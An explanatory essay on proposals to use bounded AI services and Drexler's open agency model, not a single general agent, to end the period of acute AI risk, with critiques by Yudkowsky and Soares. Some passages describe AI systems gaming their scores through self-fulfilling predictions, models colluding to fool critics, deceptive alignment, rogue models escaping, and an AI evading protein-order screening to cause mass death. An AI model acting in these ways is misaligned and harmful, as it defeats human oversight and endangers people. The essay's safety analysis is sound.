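# Narrow AI Services Instead of a General Agent for Pivotal Tasks

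## The proposal, its origin and the terms

Some AI safety researchers propose that people could use many AI systems, each doing one bounded job, to help them do the work that would end the period of greatest danger from AI. If this worked, nobody would need to build a general-purpose AI agent and trust it to do that work. Scott Alexander gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), an essay on the best-known version of the idea. Suppose somebody releases an AI agent that begins to cause harm. An anomaly-detection system picks up signs of the trouble, another system drafts plans for getting rid of the agent, and a third designs weapons that could fight it. Each system stops when its job is done, and the people who asked for the results decide what to do with them.

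### The terms

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources in bounded time. This is nearly word for word the definition on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate. The usual example is a translation program, which takes in text, produces a translation and then stops. "Narrow" describes the task and implies little about the system's ability. A translation service could surpass every human translator, and might need wide knowledge of the world to do so, and still be narrow.

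A general agent is a single AI system that plans and acts across most domains in pursuit of lasting goals. Many writers use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean such an agent, although part of the dispute is whether general intelligence has to be an agent.

The alignment problem is the problem of making a highly capable AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend, including in situations unlike its training. Pessimists expect failure in those unfamiliar situations. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Nate Soares imagines developers who want an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They could train it to make diamond-like things in many environments, but he expects that once its abilities started to generalise far beyond those environments, it would pursue something else, much as humans invented birth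 control even though natural selection favoured reproduction. Soares calls this jump in ability the "sharp left turn" and thinks researchers have basically no idea how to keep a system aimed at a chosen goal through it. AI services are attractive because people can use them without having solved this part of the problem, provided none of the services ever makes such a jump.

The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build an unsafe general agent and nothing reliably prevents it. A pivotal act is a single deliberate action large enough to end the danger that someone will build a catastrophic AI system. A pivotal process is a change of the same size that many people and institutions bring about. A pivotal task is any work that would contribute decisively to either. Services used by many people seem to suit a process better than an act, though Soares, whose wording has shaped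 the argument, refers to an act.

### Tool AI

The idea predates the term "service". Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces it to a 2011 exchange between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and funder of AI safety work. Karnofsky made the case publicly in 2012, in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute aimed for a "Friendly" AI, an agent with goals that would be safe for humanity. In an objection that a forum post reprints as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky argued that the institute had neglected a safer kind of machine.

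Karnofsky's model for that machine was Google Maps. The program considers possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that deceiving anyone would serve. Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by their instructions. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays A, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other actions that would score well on P. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky said was possible in most or all modern software. He expected it to be possible in AGI too, but was not highly confident that intelligence always divides this neatly.

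Karnofsky's "tool-AGI" would be general in ability rather than narrow, able even to help work out how to make an agent safe. Its safety would come from not taking the last step of acting on its results. He also addressed the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that such people would ignore theories of friendliness as readily as they ignored ordinary caution, so the right response was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, but it shifts much of the burden of safety from engineering to policing, and the later proposals about services also depend on such policing.

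Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a few lines of code that loop through all possible actions, predict the outcome of each and report the one with the highest score. Yudkowsky objected that no planner can do this for hard problems, because there are too many actions to try. In his example, the Rubik's Cube, it took 15 years to prove that at least one position needs 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. The people involved did this by inventing new mathematics and new code. A machine that plans better than humanity on open questions would need to be capable of similar original research. Its answers would then depend on both the user's goal and which inventions its search procedure happened to reach easily.

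The display step isn't trivial either. The true explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. Designers could respond by scoring the machine on the accuracy of its explanations. Yudkowsky used a commenter's example to show what might follow. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that he will soon die of it whatever he does. He despairs and kills himself, which meets his request by ending the disease at no cost.

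Yudkowsky also disputed the account of how ordinary software works. Computers reallocate memory without asking the user, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that ask for their input because of those requests. In most cases, he argued, human advice takes too much time or effort, or adds too little, to be worth waiting for.

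That last argument is the easiest to check, and it damages Karnofsky's forecast because whether software stops short of acting depends on the benefits and drawbacks in each job. It does much less against his claim that a system which stops short of acting is safer. The story of the patient is a warning about one kind of design, in which the machine scores an answer by what happens after somebody reads it. The 2012 exchange left open whether designers can avoid that and still get useful plans.

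### From types of machine to services

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field a common vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, sets out his four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. The fourth type is Karnofsky's tool, which the EA Forum's entry on the subject describes as an AI that resembles a tool rather than an agent. The entry notes that people have proposed tool AI as a solution "(or dissolution)" of the alignment problem, and "dissolution" is also the better word for what advocates of services hope to achieve. Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle with superhuman ability is a calculator, which comes close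 to what others would later call a service.

Bostrom also held that each type could more or less emulate the others. For instance, someone with a good enough oracle could ask it how to build a sovereign. On this view the types differ in their approach to control but have much the same ultimate capabilities, so an oracle is only as safe as the way people use it. Grace added the worry that waiting for human consent slows a machine down. Even if the delay is a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, it may be long enough for supervised systems to lose out to autonomous ones.

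In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed that general ability could belong to a large and growing collection of services rather than to a single machine. Karnofsky had pictured one powerful machine, and Bostrom's types are also single machines. Drexler's collection, which he called "comprehensive AI services", would include services that develop new services, and agents would be one product among others. In a chapter that bears directly on Yudkowsky's patient, Drexler argues that designers can optimise advice without optimising it to make people accept it, though he concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

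Drexler meant the model partly as a description of how AI development already worked and partly as a recommendation. He wrote that services could help somebody build a dangerous agent and could empower bad actors, and that his approach would mitigate the problems of controlling AGI but not solve them. According to Slate Star Codex, he assumes that someone will eventually build a self-improving general agent, and hopes that by then people will have services strong enough to contain it.

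### A critic's summary

The phrase "humans + narrow AI services" comes from Soares, who was then MIRI's executive director and did not think the plan would work. His 2022 post discusses a series of research proposals, most of them in short dialogues between himself and an imagined proponent. He warns at the start that the imagined proponents are not the real people and that he is probably misunderstanding the real people's proposals in important ways. He adds in a footnote that he did not get feedback from most of those people.

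The imagined Drexler says that good engineers would split the work among siloed services instead of letting one system do everything. Each service would be useful for some fragment of a large social or physical problem, and none would have its own goals about the future. Soares replies that this amounts to dodging the hard problem by having "humans + narrow AI services perform the pivotal act". He expects such services to be either too weak to matter or so strong that the whole alignment problem arises again within one of the silos.

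Later in the post, Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger asks him why he does not count a related proposal of Drexler's as an attack on the central problem. Soares restates the idea as the possibility that humans deploying narrow AIs will be able to end the acute risk period before an AGI can. This version is closer to what Alexander found in Drexler's report. It describes a race and does not require any single decisive act. Soares's objection also changes. He now says that systems not confined to a silo will snowball in ability and end the world before people using narrow AI services can save it.

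The summary is Soares's condensed version of Drexler's view, and Soares says it may be a bad one. It is still useful because it names a definite result, the end of the acute risk period, that the plan could fail to deliver. A weakness in the summary isn't necessarily a weakness in Drexler's report. Soares is glad that some people are trying to find a way around the problem, but he complains that hardly anyone is working on it directly.

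### Three political concerns

The same post contains a dialogue with an imagined Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, who suggests that the companies building AGI should agree not to race, or that governments should coordinate globally or regulate the use of AI. Soares is doubtful, arguing that coordination on that scale is impossible, that officials cannot tell real solutions from bad ones, and that the cost of building an unaligned AGI falls every year.

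Soares argues in some detail only for the claim about coordination, and asserts the other two in half a sentence each. He was close to the organisations involved, and judges that the chance of an agreement among them had gone by late 2015. On governments, he points out that the world had just been warned about pandemics, and that anyone who expects sweeping cooperation on AI later should be able to get it on pandemic preparedness now. He also endorses attempts to prove him wrong, and says that sufficiently good global coordination would be enough to win.

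He aimed these remarks at political solutions, not services, but they apply to services too, because a slow plan needs other people to hold off while it works. Let S be the time that people and their services need to complete the pivotal task, and A the time until somebody builds an unsafe general agent. The plan can succeed only if S is less than A. Agreements and regulation would lengthen A, if anyone could secure them. Falling costs shorten it, since each year more groups can afford the attempt. Officials who cannot recognise a good plan will lengthen S by losing time on bad ones, or will finish a task that doesn't reduce the danger. Services might make good plans harder to recognise, because they can produce proposals faster than any committee can assess them, and some of those proposals, like Yudkowsky's protein, will be ones that the people in charge cannot verify.

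### What has to be true

The proposal therefore rests on four claims, and it fails if any one of them is false. Even if each claim had an 80 per cent chance of holding, and the claims were independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 41 per cent. They are probably not independent, since a change that makes one more likely to hold can make another less likely.

The proposal requires a task that people could actually do and that would end the acute risk period, whereas most useful work would only make the period a little safer. The services must be capable enough to make the difference on that task, even though each has a bounded job and none pursues the whole. They must also be safe in combination, which doesn't follow from each being safe alone and becomes harder to secure as the services become more capable and people connect more of them. Finally, there must be time to build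 the services, use them under human supervision and finish the task before somebody else builds the general agent that the proposal is meant to avoid.

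## How people and bounded AI services would do a large task

A task big enough to end the acute risk period would involve many kinds of work, and no single bounded service could do them all. Advocates therefore have to explain where new services would come from when needed, and how people would combine the ones they have. Drexler's 2019 report deals mainly with the first question, and his 2023 open agency model deals with how to divide a large job among services and people.

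### Services that build other services

Drexler begins with how engineers already develop AI systems. They find out what users want, build and test a system, release it, watch how it performs and build a better version. Each step is a task, so in principle an AI service could do it. His list of development services includes interpreting requests, asking for clarification, suggesting designs, testing, monitoring systems in use and upgrading them.

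Drexler argues that automation can reach all of this work. He assumes that advances in AI will let people automate every human task bit by bit, including the parts of AI research that people still do. The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on that assumption. Drexler could point to some early progress. By 2017 researchers were using automated search to tune neural networks, find better training algorithms and design network architectures. People still had to define what to search over, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

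If AI speeds up AI research, the results can speed it up again. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1966 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often pictured it inside one agent that keeps rewriting itself, whereas Drexler locates it in the research process as a whole. Designing chips, creating benchmarks and searching for architectures are loosely connected jobs, and none of them requires competence at everything. One system can produce a training algorithm, a second can use it to train a third, and people can test the third before they release it. This improves the technology without any system modifying itself, though the process could also produce a self-modifying agent.

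Drexler thinks that engineers have practical reasons to keep development separate from use. A translation program doesn't need to include the machinery for building AI systems. A company that makes self-driving cars can pool data from millions of miles of driving a day across its fleet, train a new version centrally, and test it before any car receives it. A car that rewrote its own software could learn only from its own trips, and nobody would have tested the result.

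He also argues that people can supervise this process without slowing it down much. Basic research produces better algorithms and training methods, and he thinks it could run fast with little human guidance. Applications need much more guidance, but developers have to provide that anyway to find out what their customers want. The distinction is useful, but it gives less protection than it seems to, because if Soares is right to expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in a system's abilities, a fast and lightly supervised research loop is where it would be likely to happen.

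The word "comprehensive" in Drexler's name for the model, comprehensive AI services, refers to the range of tasks that the services cover. He pictures a space in which every task and every service has a position, with similar ones close together. Software can look for the service nearest to a new task. If none is close enough, the services that develop new services create one for it. Drexler calls this "tiling task-space". The collection comes ever closer to covering every task, and he regards this open-ended ability to produce new abilities as general intelligence. Complex tasks need several services at once, so some services coordinate others.

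### The model as a diagram

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents a simple version of Drexler's model as a causal influence diagram, which shows what a system decides, what information it has at the time and what it is trying to achieve. Squares stand for decisions, and diamonds stand for utilities, the quantities that the decision-maker tries to maximize. Other nodes stand for facts about the world. Solid arrows show what causes what, and dotted arrows into a square show what the decision-maker knows when it decides.

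An ordinary learning agent takes an action *A₁* in a state of the world *S₁*, and together these determine the next state, *S₂*. Each state yields a reward, and the agent chooses actions to maximise the total, *R₁* + *R₂* + *R₃* and so on. An early action can therefore be worthwhile just because it puts the agent in a stronger position later. This is one reason researchers worry that agents with long-term goals will gather resources and power.

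The diagram of comprehensive AI services gives each service its own decision and utility. One service's output can be another's input. For example, one service might supply a model of the world, another might use it to make plans, and a third might make decisions. If *D¹* and *U¹* are the first service's decision and utility, the second service can receive *D¹* and choose *D²* to increase *U²*. No service tries to increase the sum of all the utilities. Everitt and colleagues say that each service has limited resources and a short-term goal, but that the collection can be very competent. They also warn that the collection doesn't fit naturally into a diagram designed for agents. The diagram can show a bad incentive inside one service, but it is a poor guide to how the services will behave together.

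A system with a short-term goal can still have bad incentives. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that predicts share prices and is scored after traders have read its prediction. It could predict that a company's shares will be worthless within a week. If enough people believe this, the company may go bankrupt, and the system would receive a perfect score for accuracy. In the diagram, a path runs from the system's decision through the world to its utility. One remedy is to score the system as if nobody had read its answer, which breaks that path. Designers would have to check for such paths in every service whose score depends on what people do with its output.

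### Learning and acting

Much of Drexler's case depends on separating competence from learning. People call a child intelligent for what she can learn and an expert intelligent for what he can already do. The two usually go together in humans, but an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that performs its task without learning further.

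When Drexler returned to the report in 2023, he thought language models had strengthened this point, because they had learnt a great deal from text without having to act in the world. Developers could therefore have separate systems for learning and for acting.

Freezing a system's parameters before release makes it safer because people use the same version that testers examined. However, it also preserves any bad tendencies that the tests missed. Everitt and colleagues point out that a trained system acts as if it were still pursuing the reward from its training, even after the reward stops. A frozen model can also write notes and read them later, so the people in charge need to control its memory as well as its parameters. Freezing the system gives them time to look for problems before release, but this helps only if they know how to find them.

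### Who does what in an open agency

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* turned these ideas into a way of organising large projects. Generative models receive a goal as a prompt and propose many different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Separate AI agents then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Further systems audit the work, and people revise the plan based on the audits.

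A single agent would do all of this internally. It might make plans nobody else could read, and might resist attempts to change its goals. In an open agency, people change the goal by giving the planning models a different prompt. The plans have to be readable, at least by the systems that carry them out, and Drexler says people should be ready to reject any plan with a poor explanation. He accepts that a single agent may be fine for playing a board game or driving a car. The open agency is for jobs that need many skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

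The roles place no limit on how capable the systems are. In Drexler's words, "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and large models of any ability could fill any or all of the roles. The safety is supposed to come from what each system receives, what it has the authority to do and who checks its work. Allowing highly capable systems answers Soares's worry that services would be too weak to matter, but not his worry about strong services. The planners and critics could also be very similar models, which makes collusion between them a serious concern.

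It is less clear how much of the choosing people would do themselves. One reader of Drexler's post objected that an arrangement with so many human parts would be too slow to defeat a hostile AI. Another replied that AI systems could do the evaluation in real time, using models of human preferences. The first reader, who had assumed that people would approve each decision, then dropped the objection about speed. But this solution removes the people, and their involvement is a large part of the reason to trust an open agency.

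In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) returns the choice of plans to humans, with AI systems as advisers. His 2019 report partly addresses the problem of speed. Tactical decisions often have to be quick, so there will be pressure to hand them to machines, but in strategic decisions quality matters more and people can take their time. This division works well for a factory, but to defend against an attack by a hostile AI, people would probably have to authorise the defences in advance and then let them run.

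### An example: developing and distributing a vaccine

Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading and a government wants to vaccinate its population within a year. It could organise the work as follows.

| Role | What it receives | Its job | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning models | The virus's genetic sequence, published research, the budget and the deadline | Propose complete plans, from the type of vaccine to its delivery | When they have submitted their plans |
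| Critics | One plan and the evidence for it, without the name of the model that wrote it | Find faults, missing costs and doubtful assumptions | When they have filed a report |
| Health officials | The plans, the criticisms and advice from other models | Choose a plan or ask for new ones | They keep their authority throughout |
| Design service | The viral protein that the vaccine should imitate, and safety limits | Rank 50 candidate molecules | At 50 candidates, or when its computing budget runs out |
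| Trial service | The approved trial protocol and the volunteers' records | Schedule doses and check-ups | After the last check-up |
| Delivery service | Vaccine stocks, clinic locations and refrigerator space | Plan one week's deliveries | When that week's plan is ready |
| Auditing services | The approved plan, spending, trial results and reports of side effects | Report where events differ from the plan | After each monthly report, until officials order the next |

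Officials might receive twenty plans and reject fifteen after reading the criticisms. They choose one of the remaining five and release money for the first stage only. The design service produces its 50 candidates, laboratory staff make and test them, and officials decide which two should go into trials. If one of the two causes a dangerous reaction, the auditing services report it and officials stop that trial. Officials can then fund another candidate or ask the planning models for a new plan, with the trial data in the prompt.

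The design service has a lot of knowledge about proteins and perhaps about much else, but it doesn't control the trials or the money. It also doesn't need to be told who should get the vaccine first. Officials could choose to start with nurses, or with people over 70, and give that choice to the delivery service as a rule. Drexler likewise argues that services could automate biomedical research in general without anyone having to define human welfare.

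The rule has to be a good one, though. If officials ask for as many vaccinations per week as possible, the delivery service may send everything to large cities, where each van reaches more people. An auditing service would detect this only if somebody had set it to compare regions. A forecasting service could go wrong in the same way as the predictor of share prices. If it forecasts low demand in a district, officials may send few doses there, so few people get vaccinated and the forecast appears correct. Officials could guard against this by withholding some of the forecasts at random and scoring the service only on those.

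The arrangement would save time on planning and design but much less on the trials, because volunteers' bodies take weeks to respond and rare side effects take longer to appear. The trials also do more for safety than any of the AI critics, because they test the vaccine itself. Officials can find out whether it works even if nobody understands how the design service produced it.

### Which problem does this avoid?

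Dividing the task this way removes some difficult requirements. People make the choices that depend on human values, so nobody has to give a machine a full account of those values. They also don't have to build a system that they can trust forever. The makers of a dominant agent might have only one chance to set its goals, while people running an open agency can change a prompt, replace a model or cancel the next stage. If they notice an error before it has irreversible effects, they will usually lose a stage of the project rather than control of the future.

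People would still have to specify each task well enough, as the example of the cities shows. Drexler suggests that models trained to predict human approval could flag instructions that most people would object to. The services would also have to be reliable, and several critics trained on the same data may all miss the same error. Misuse remains possible because a service that can design vaccines may contain knowledge that would help somebody design a weapon. Officials can also make bad choices even when the services give them excellent advice.

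One commenter on *The Open Agency Model* predicted that the arrangement as a whole would create strong pressure to obtain larger budgets, even if every component was mostly aligned. Another compared the problem to the tragedy of the commons and to companies that behave badly although good people work for them. In the vaccine project, a service that reports good progress is more likely to receive money for the next stage. If developers keep the versions that win funding, they may select for optimistic reports. Separate auditors reduce this risk, but somebody also has to decide which auditors to keep.

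One reader also asked what the proposal adds to the ordinary practice of giving an organisation AI tools. It may be less new than its name suggests. Drexler says that people often use AI this way already, for instance to plan a trip, and he claims that the pattern scales. If so, ordinary use is evidence that the pattern is practical, but only weak evidence that it stays safe when the systems understand far more than the people choosing between their plans.

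Whether this approach avoids the central alignment problem depends on what that problem is. In 2022, David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, published a related design that relies on formal specifications. In the discussion, he answered Soares's charge that such plans dodge the hard part. Davidad said he wouldn't object to the charge if the central problem was to build something that humanity would be happy to defer to forever. He thought people would need to solve that problem eventually, but he defended his plan as a compromise in the meantime, given the shortage of time and the lack of theoretical progress.

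A commenter replied that this set the bar too high. The commenter saw the central problem as building a system that gains enough new understanding to achieve something impressive in the real world, without killing you. The commenter added that it was debatable how much of this understanding people would need to end the acute risk period, partly because humanity already gains new understanding, though too slowly. Davidad answered that his plan would mostly organise existing science, and would apply superhuman ingenuity to engineering, which he thought was where large effects on the world come from.

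The commenter's definition is closer to what Soares had in mind, since a sharp left turn would be dangerous even if people planned to use the system for one project and then switch it off. So Davidad conceded a weaker charge than the one Soares made. Davidad's distinction between science and engineering helps only to the extent that people can check the engineering, because a design that uses only familiar physics can still be far too complicated for anyone to follow.

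Vaccines are a favourable case because people can test a candidate on thirty volunteers before giving it to thirty million people. There may be no such trial for a plan to end the acute risk period, which might have to work the first time and against opponents who adapt to it. Open agencies seem to avoid the problem that davidad described. They also avoid much of the commenter's problem when people can test results in small, reversible steps. For other tasks, they still need a planning system that understands more than its users do, and they add critics and auditors to make its mistakes or deceptions easier to catch. That may be a large improvement over trusting a single agent, but the planning system's alignment still matters.

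### What Drexler has changed

Drexler has changed his mind most about general models. In 2019 he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and he argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services and no more useful. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 forum post, criticised his report for neglecting foundation models. That year, Drexler wrote that language models had shown one system could have very broad abilities, which significantly weakened his argument that general agents would be too complex. He thought such agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably develop them. He added that language models could readily act out the worst kinds of agent behaviour, regardless of what a theory of rational goals might predict.

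In June 2025, Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* described generality as a specialised job, in which a large model interprets the request, keeps track of the context and passes parts of the work to smaller models. He argues on economic grounds that training costs rise roughly with the square of a model's size, so the computing budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would then pay for 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 of 5 billion. He admits that specialists have other costs, such as finding experts to choose the training data. He gives the example of Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model coordinates 150 biomedical tools and 59 databases.

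This version is closer than the 2019 one to how developers now build AI systems, but it is also more exposed to Soares's criticism, because a general system near the centre again decides what the other systems do. Drexler recognises part of the danger, noting that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous resources while having few abilities of its own. Auditors would have to watch the coordinator's instructions at least as closely as the specialists' work.

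The services' main purpose has also shifted towards defence. The 2019 report already suggested that they could help secure the world against dangerous agents, but much of it argued that people would have little reason to build such agents. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler says that solving alignment isn't necessary for safety, because people can use advanced AI without packaging it as a single entity, and wouldn't be sufficient, because somebody careless or malicious could still build a dangerous system. He therefore argues that lasting safety requires lasting defences, and he expects restrictions on AI development to become less effective as training gets cheaper and capabilities spread across many small models.

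Drexler goes further in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from after November 2025. He imagines countries using AI to design and build defences so quickly and on such a scale that attacking becomes pointless, while inspections reassure each side that the other isn't preparing to strike. He thinks governments could switch to this strategy late if analysts had worked out the options beforehand. He still sees a real risk of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while hiding other aims. But he treats it as a problem for engineers and governments to manage, and denies that it follows inevitably from high capability. The services now have to help people build defences that hold even if somebody else builds a dangerous agent, which is a much harder job than making agents unnecessary.

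## Whether limited systems can do anything large enough

The most direct challenge to using limited systems for pivotal tasks comes from Yudkowsky, who argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that no system weak enough to be harmless could provide the kind of protection Drexler now wants.

### The weak pivotal act argument

Yudkowsky calls a system passively safe if it is too weak to do serious harm, whatever its goals. A sponge is passively safe, he points out, but making one won't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. A weak pivotal act would be something a passively safe system could do that would still stop everyone else from building a catastrophic one. Yudkowsky says nobody has named such an act because none exists.

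His argument rests on four premises:

1. Once one group can build a catastrophic AI system, others will soon be able to, and at least one of them will.
2. Only a very large intervention in the world could stop all of them.
3. If people need AI for that intervention, it must require thinking that they cannot do themselves.
4. A system capable of such thinking would be dangerous unless its makers had aligned it.

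The premise about other groups is a forecast. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading group gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He says that if every powerful group held back, they would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. His estimates of how soon somebody else would destroy the world range from six months to three years, a difference that matters a lot to anyone who relies on slow institutions. The size of the necessary intervention is also an empirical question, since it depends on how many groups would refuse to stop and how well they could hide.

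The step from needing AI to needing superhuman thought looks weakest. Yudkowsky justifies it by arguing that people cannot solve the problem now because they face opponents of about their own ability who don't want them to solve it. But people also leave many things undone that they know how to do, because the work would take too many hours. Programmers know how to repair most kinds of security flaw, for example, but there is far more faulty software than they have time to repair. AI services of ordinary ability could change that if people ran enough of them. Opponents can run the same services, however, so the extra labour helps only where defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

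Yudkowsky supports the last premise with a claim about how abilities spread. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every method of driving a red car also works on a blue one. Similarly, he thinks, the methods that solve the problems people care about will also solve problems they would rather leave unsolved. Training is also difficult because developers can let a system fail a million times at a safe, inexpensive task, but not at a world-changing one. The system therefore has to apply what it learned to circumstances far outside its training. Experiments can test how far abilities spread, at least in existing systems.

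Even if all four premises hold, they rule out only plans that rely on weakness for safety. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't exclude an open agency, which relies on divided authority, but it makes the agency's safety depend entirely on that division. His standard for success is also low, since he would accept a system that completed a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

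### Why the example is destroying chips

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors that developers use to train AI models. Tiny machines would hunt down and destroy the chips worldwide. He says he doesn't advocate this, and thinks an AI that did it would be needlessly hard to align because the machines would have to work in a very complicated environment. He believes that every known pivotal act is politically unacceptable, so he chose one that he could disown. He uses it as a "mild overestimate" of the power that the real task would require. If it weren't an overestimate, he adds, burning the chips would be the smallest sufficient act and therefore the right answer.

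People can use the example to test an alignment proposal quickly by asking whether it would work on a system powerful enough to shut down all the world's GPUs. But nobody can tell how mild the overestimate is without comparing the example to more realistic candidates, and Yudkowsky doesn't name any. A commenter on one of Critch's essays called the example a toy proposal and wanted a wider search for acts that would be less destructive and easier to align.

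Another objection is a particular problem for AI services. Someone who uses a narrow system for a pivotal act must first work out the details of the act, which are likely to be extremely complicated. In an open agency, planning models would do much of that work, so they would need some of the understanding that worries Yudkowsky.

### What counts as large enough

The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term by an act's effects a billion years later. It compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are catastrophic ones. A joker that permanently kept aces from appearing would be pivotal. So would a card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent, even though the dealing would continue. A card that slowed the dealing by 1 per cent, or raised the chance of a red ace from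 50 to 51 per cent, would be welcome but not pivotal.

This definition is broader than ending the acute risk period, because it also covers acts that greatly improve the odds. It deliberately excludes small contributions, because almost any good project can look relevant to AI risk if someone adds enough steps to the argument. For example, someone could argue that jobs for lorry drivers help the economy, which keeps countries friendly, which prevents an arms race. A forum post called *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* repeats the warning against stretching the term.

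Most recent proposals are relatively modest. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggest speeding up particular AI applications that reduce the risk of catastrophe. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) was more ambitious. It imagined an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI agent.

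| Task | What it needs from AI | What it needs from people | Effect on the danger | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI hardware | Analysis of inspection data without leaking secrets | Access to data centres and the power to punish violations | Holds it off while the monitoring works | Forethought, as a way to verify treaties in general; Arbital treats a world government with strong monitoring as a borderline case |
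| Hardening software | Finding and repairing flaws in vast amounts of code | Installing repairs and replacing old devices | Reduces it | Forethought; Critch |
| Defence against pandemics | Screening requests for synthetic viruses and detecting outbreaks | Screening by every supplier, and a quick response | Reduces one part of it | Forethought |
| Enhancing human intelligence | New biology, or software copies of human brains | Volunteers, trials and possibly decades | Could greatly improve the odds without ending it | Arbital |
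| Reaching and verifying an agreement | Searching for acceptable terms and handling secrets | Willingness to agree and to enforce the terms | Could end it if the agreement covered everyone and lasted | Forethought |
| Research on alignment | Results that people can check | Judging the results and getting every developer to use them | Could greatly improve the odds without ending it | Forethought |

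Hardware monitoring seems ideal for services because it requires constant, tedious analysis. Forethought suggests that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors if countries could trust them not to reveal what else they saw. But the monitoring system has to be secure against the agents it is meant to catch. In the discussion of Critch's immune system, one reader said that engineers can already make systems effectively impossible to hack by using unmodifiable code, duplicate hardware and very few inputs. Another replied that a detector of rogue AI would need many complicated inputs and regular updates, so a capable attacker could probably get in. That objection is persuasive for such a detector, but much less so for a simple meter that records a building's electricity use.

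Yudkowsky asked Critch whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman systems would have to rewrite all software so that nobody could hack it, even through physical weaknesses such as Rowhammer. That attack changes stored data by repeatedly disturbing nearby memory. The reader who had defended unhackable systems answered that Rowhammer works only under narrow conditions. The attacker must know the target's hardware and software, run code on it and have minutes to days of uninterrupted time. Much security work therefore needs labour more than genius. Better security would make it harder to steal powerful models and harder for a rogue model to escape, but it would not stop a developer from building an unsafe agent on their own computers.

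In Yudkowsky's account of how an AI system might kill everyone, the system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or persuades somebody to mix the proteins into the first stage of a tiny factory. Suppliers who screened their orders as a defence against pandemics might interrupt this. But software that looks for known dangerous viruses could easily miss proteins for an unfamiliar machine, and a capable agent could look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Screening is still worth having against human attackers, who are more likely to start from a known virus.

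In one Arbital example of enhancing human intelligence, people use an AI system to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They copy fifty researchers and run the copies 10,000 times faster, so a century of alignment research takes less than four days. The researchers might still fail, but they would work much faster than anyone they were racing. However, the system has to be able to build molecular nanotechnology, so it isn't weak by Yudkowsky's standard, and a detailed brain scan could also help somebody build a dangerous AI modelled on the brain. Services that help geneticists might be much safer, but a child born with enhanced intelligence would need about twenty years to become a researcher, and Yudkowsky allows at most three years.

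One reader of *AGI Ruin* replied that there were many weak pivotal acts, since narrow AI could help the leading powers agree on emergency regulation. Yudkowsky answered that he could coordinate the superpowers himself if they were willing. He said more intelligence would help only if the plan was to control their minds, and a system that could do that would be powerful enough to kill everyone. The reader thought that there was plenty of room between Yudkowsky's powers of persuasion and mind control, and that merely demonstrating a very persuasive narrow system in public might frighten governments into acting.

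Yudkowsky underrates how often willing parties fail to agree because they cannot trust each other or process enough information. Forethought's tools address both problems. A program could examine far more possible agreements than diplomats have time for, or compare two countries' secrets without revealing them to either. But it can't help much if one side would rather race. The public demonstration is a better answer to that problem and requires no mind control, but it shows only that a danger exists. Governments must still decide what to do about it.

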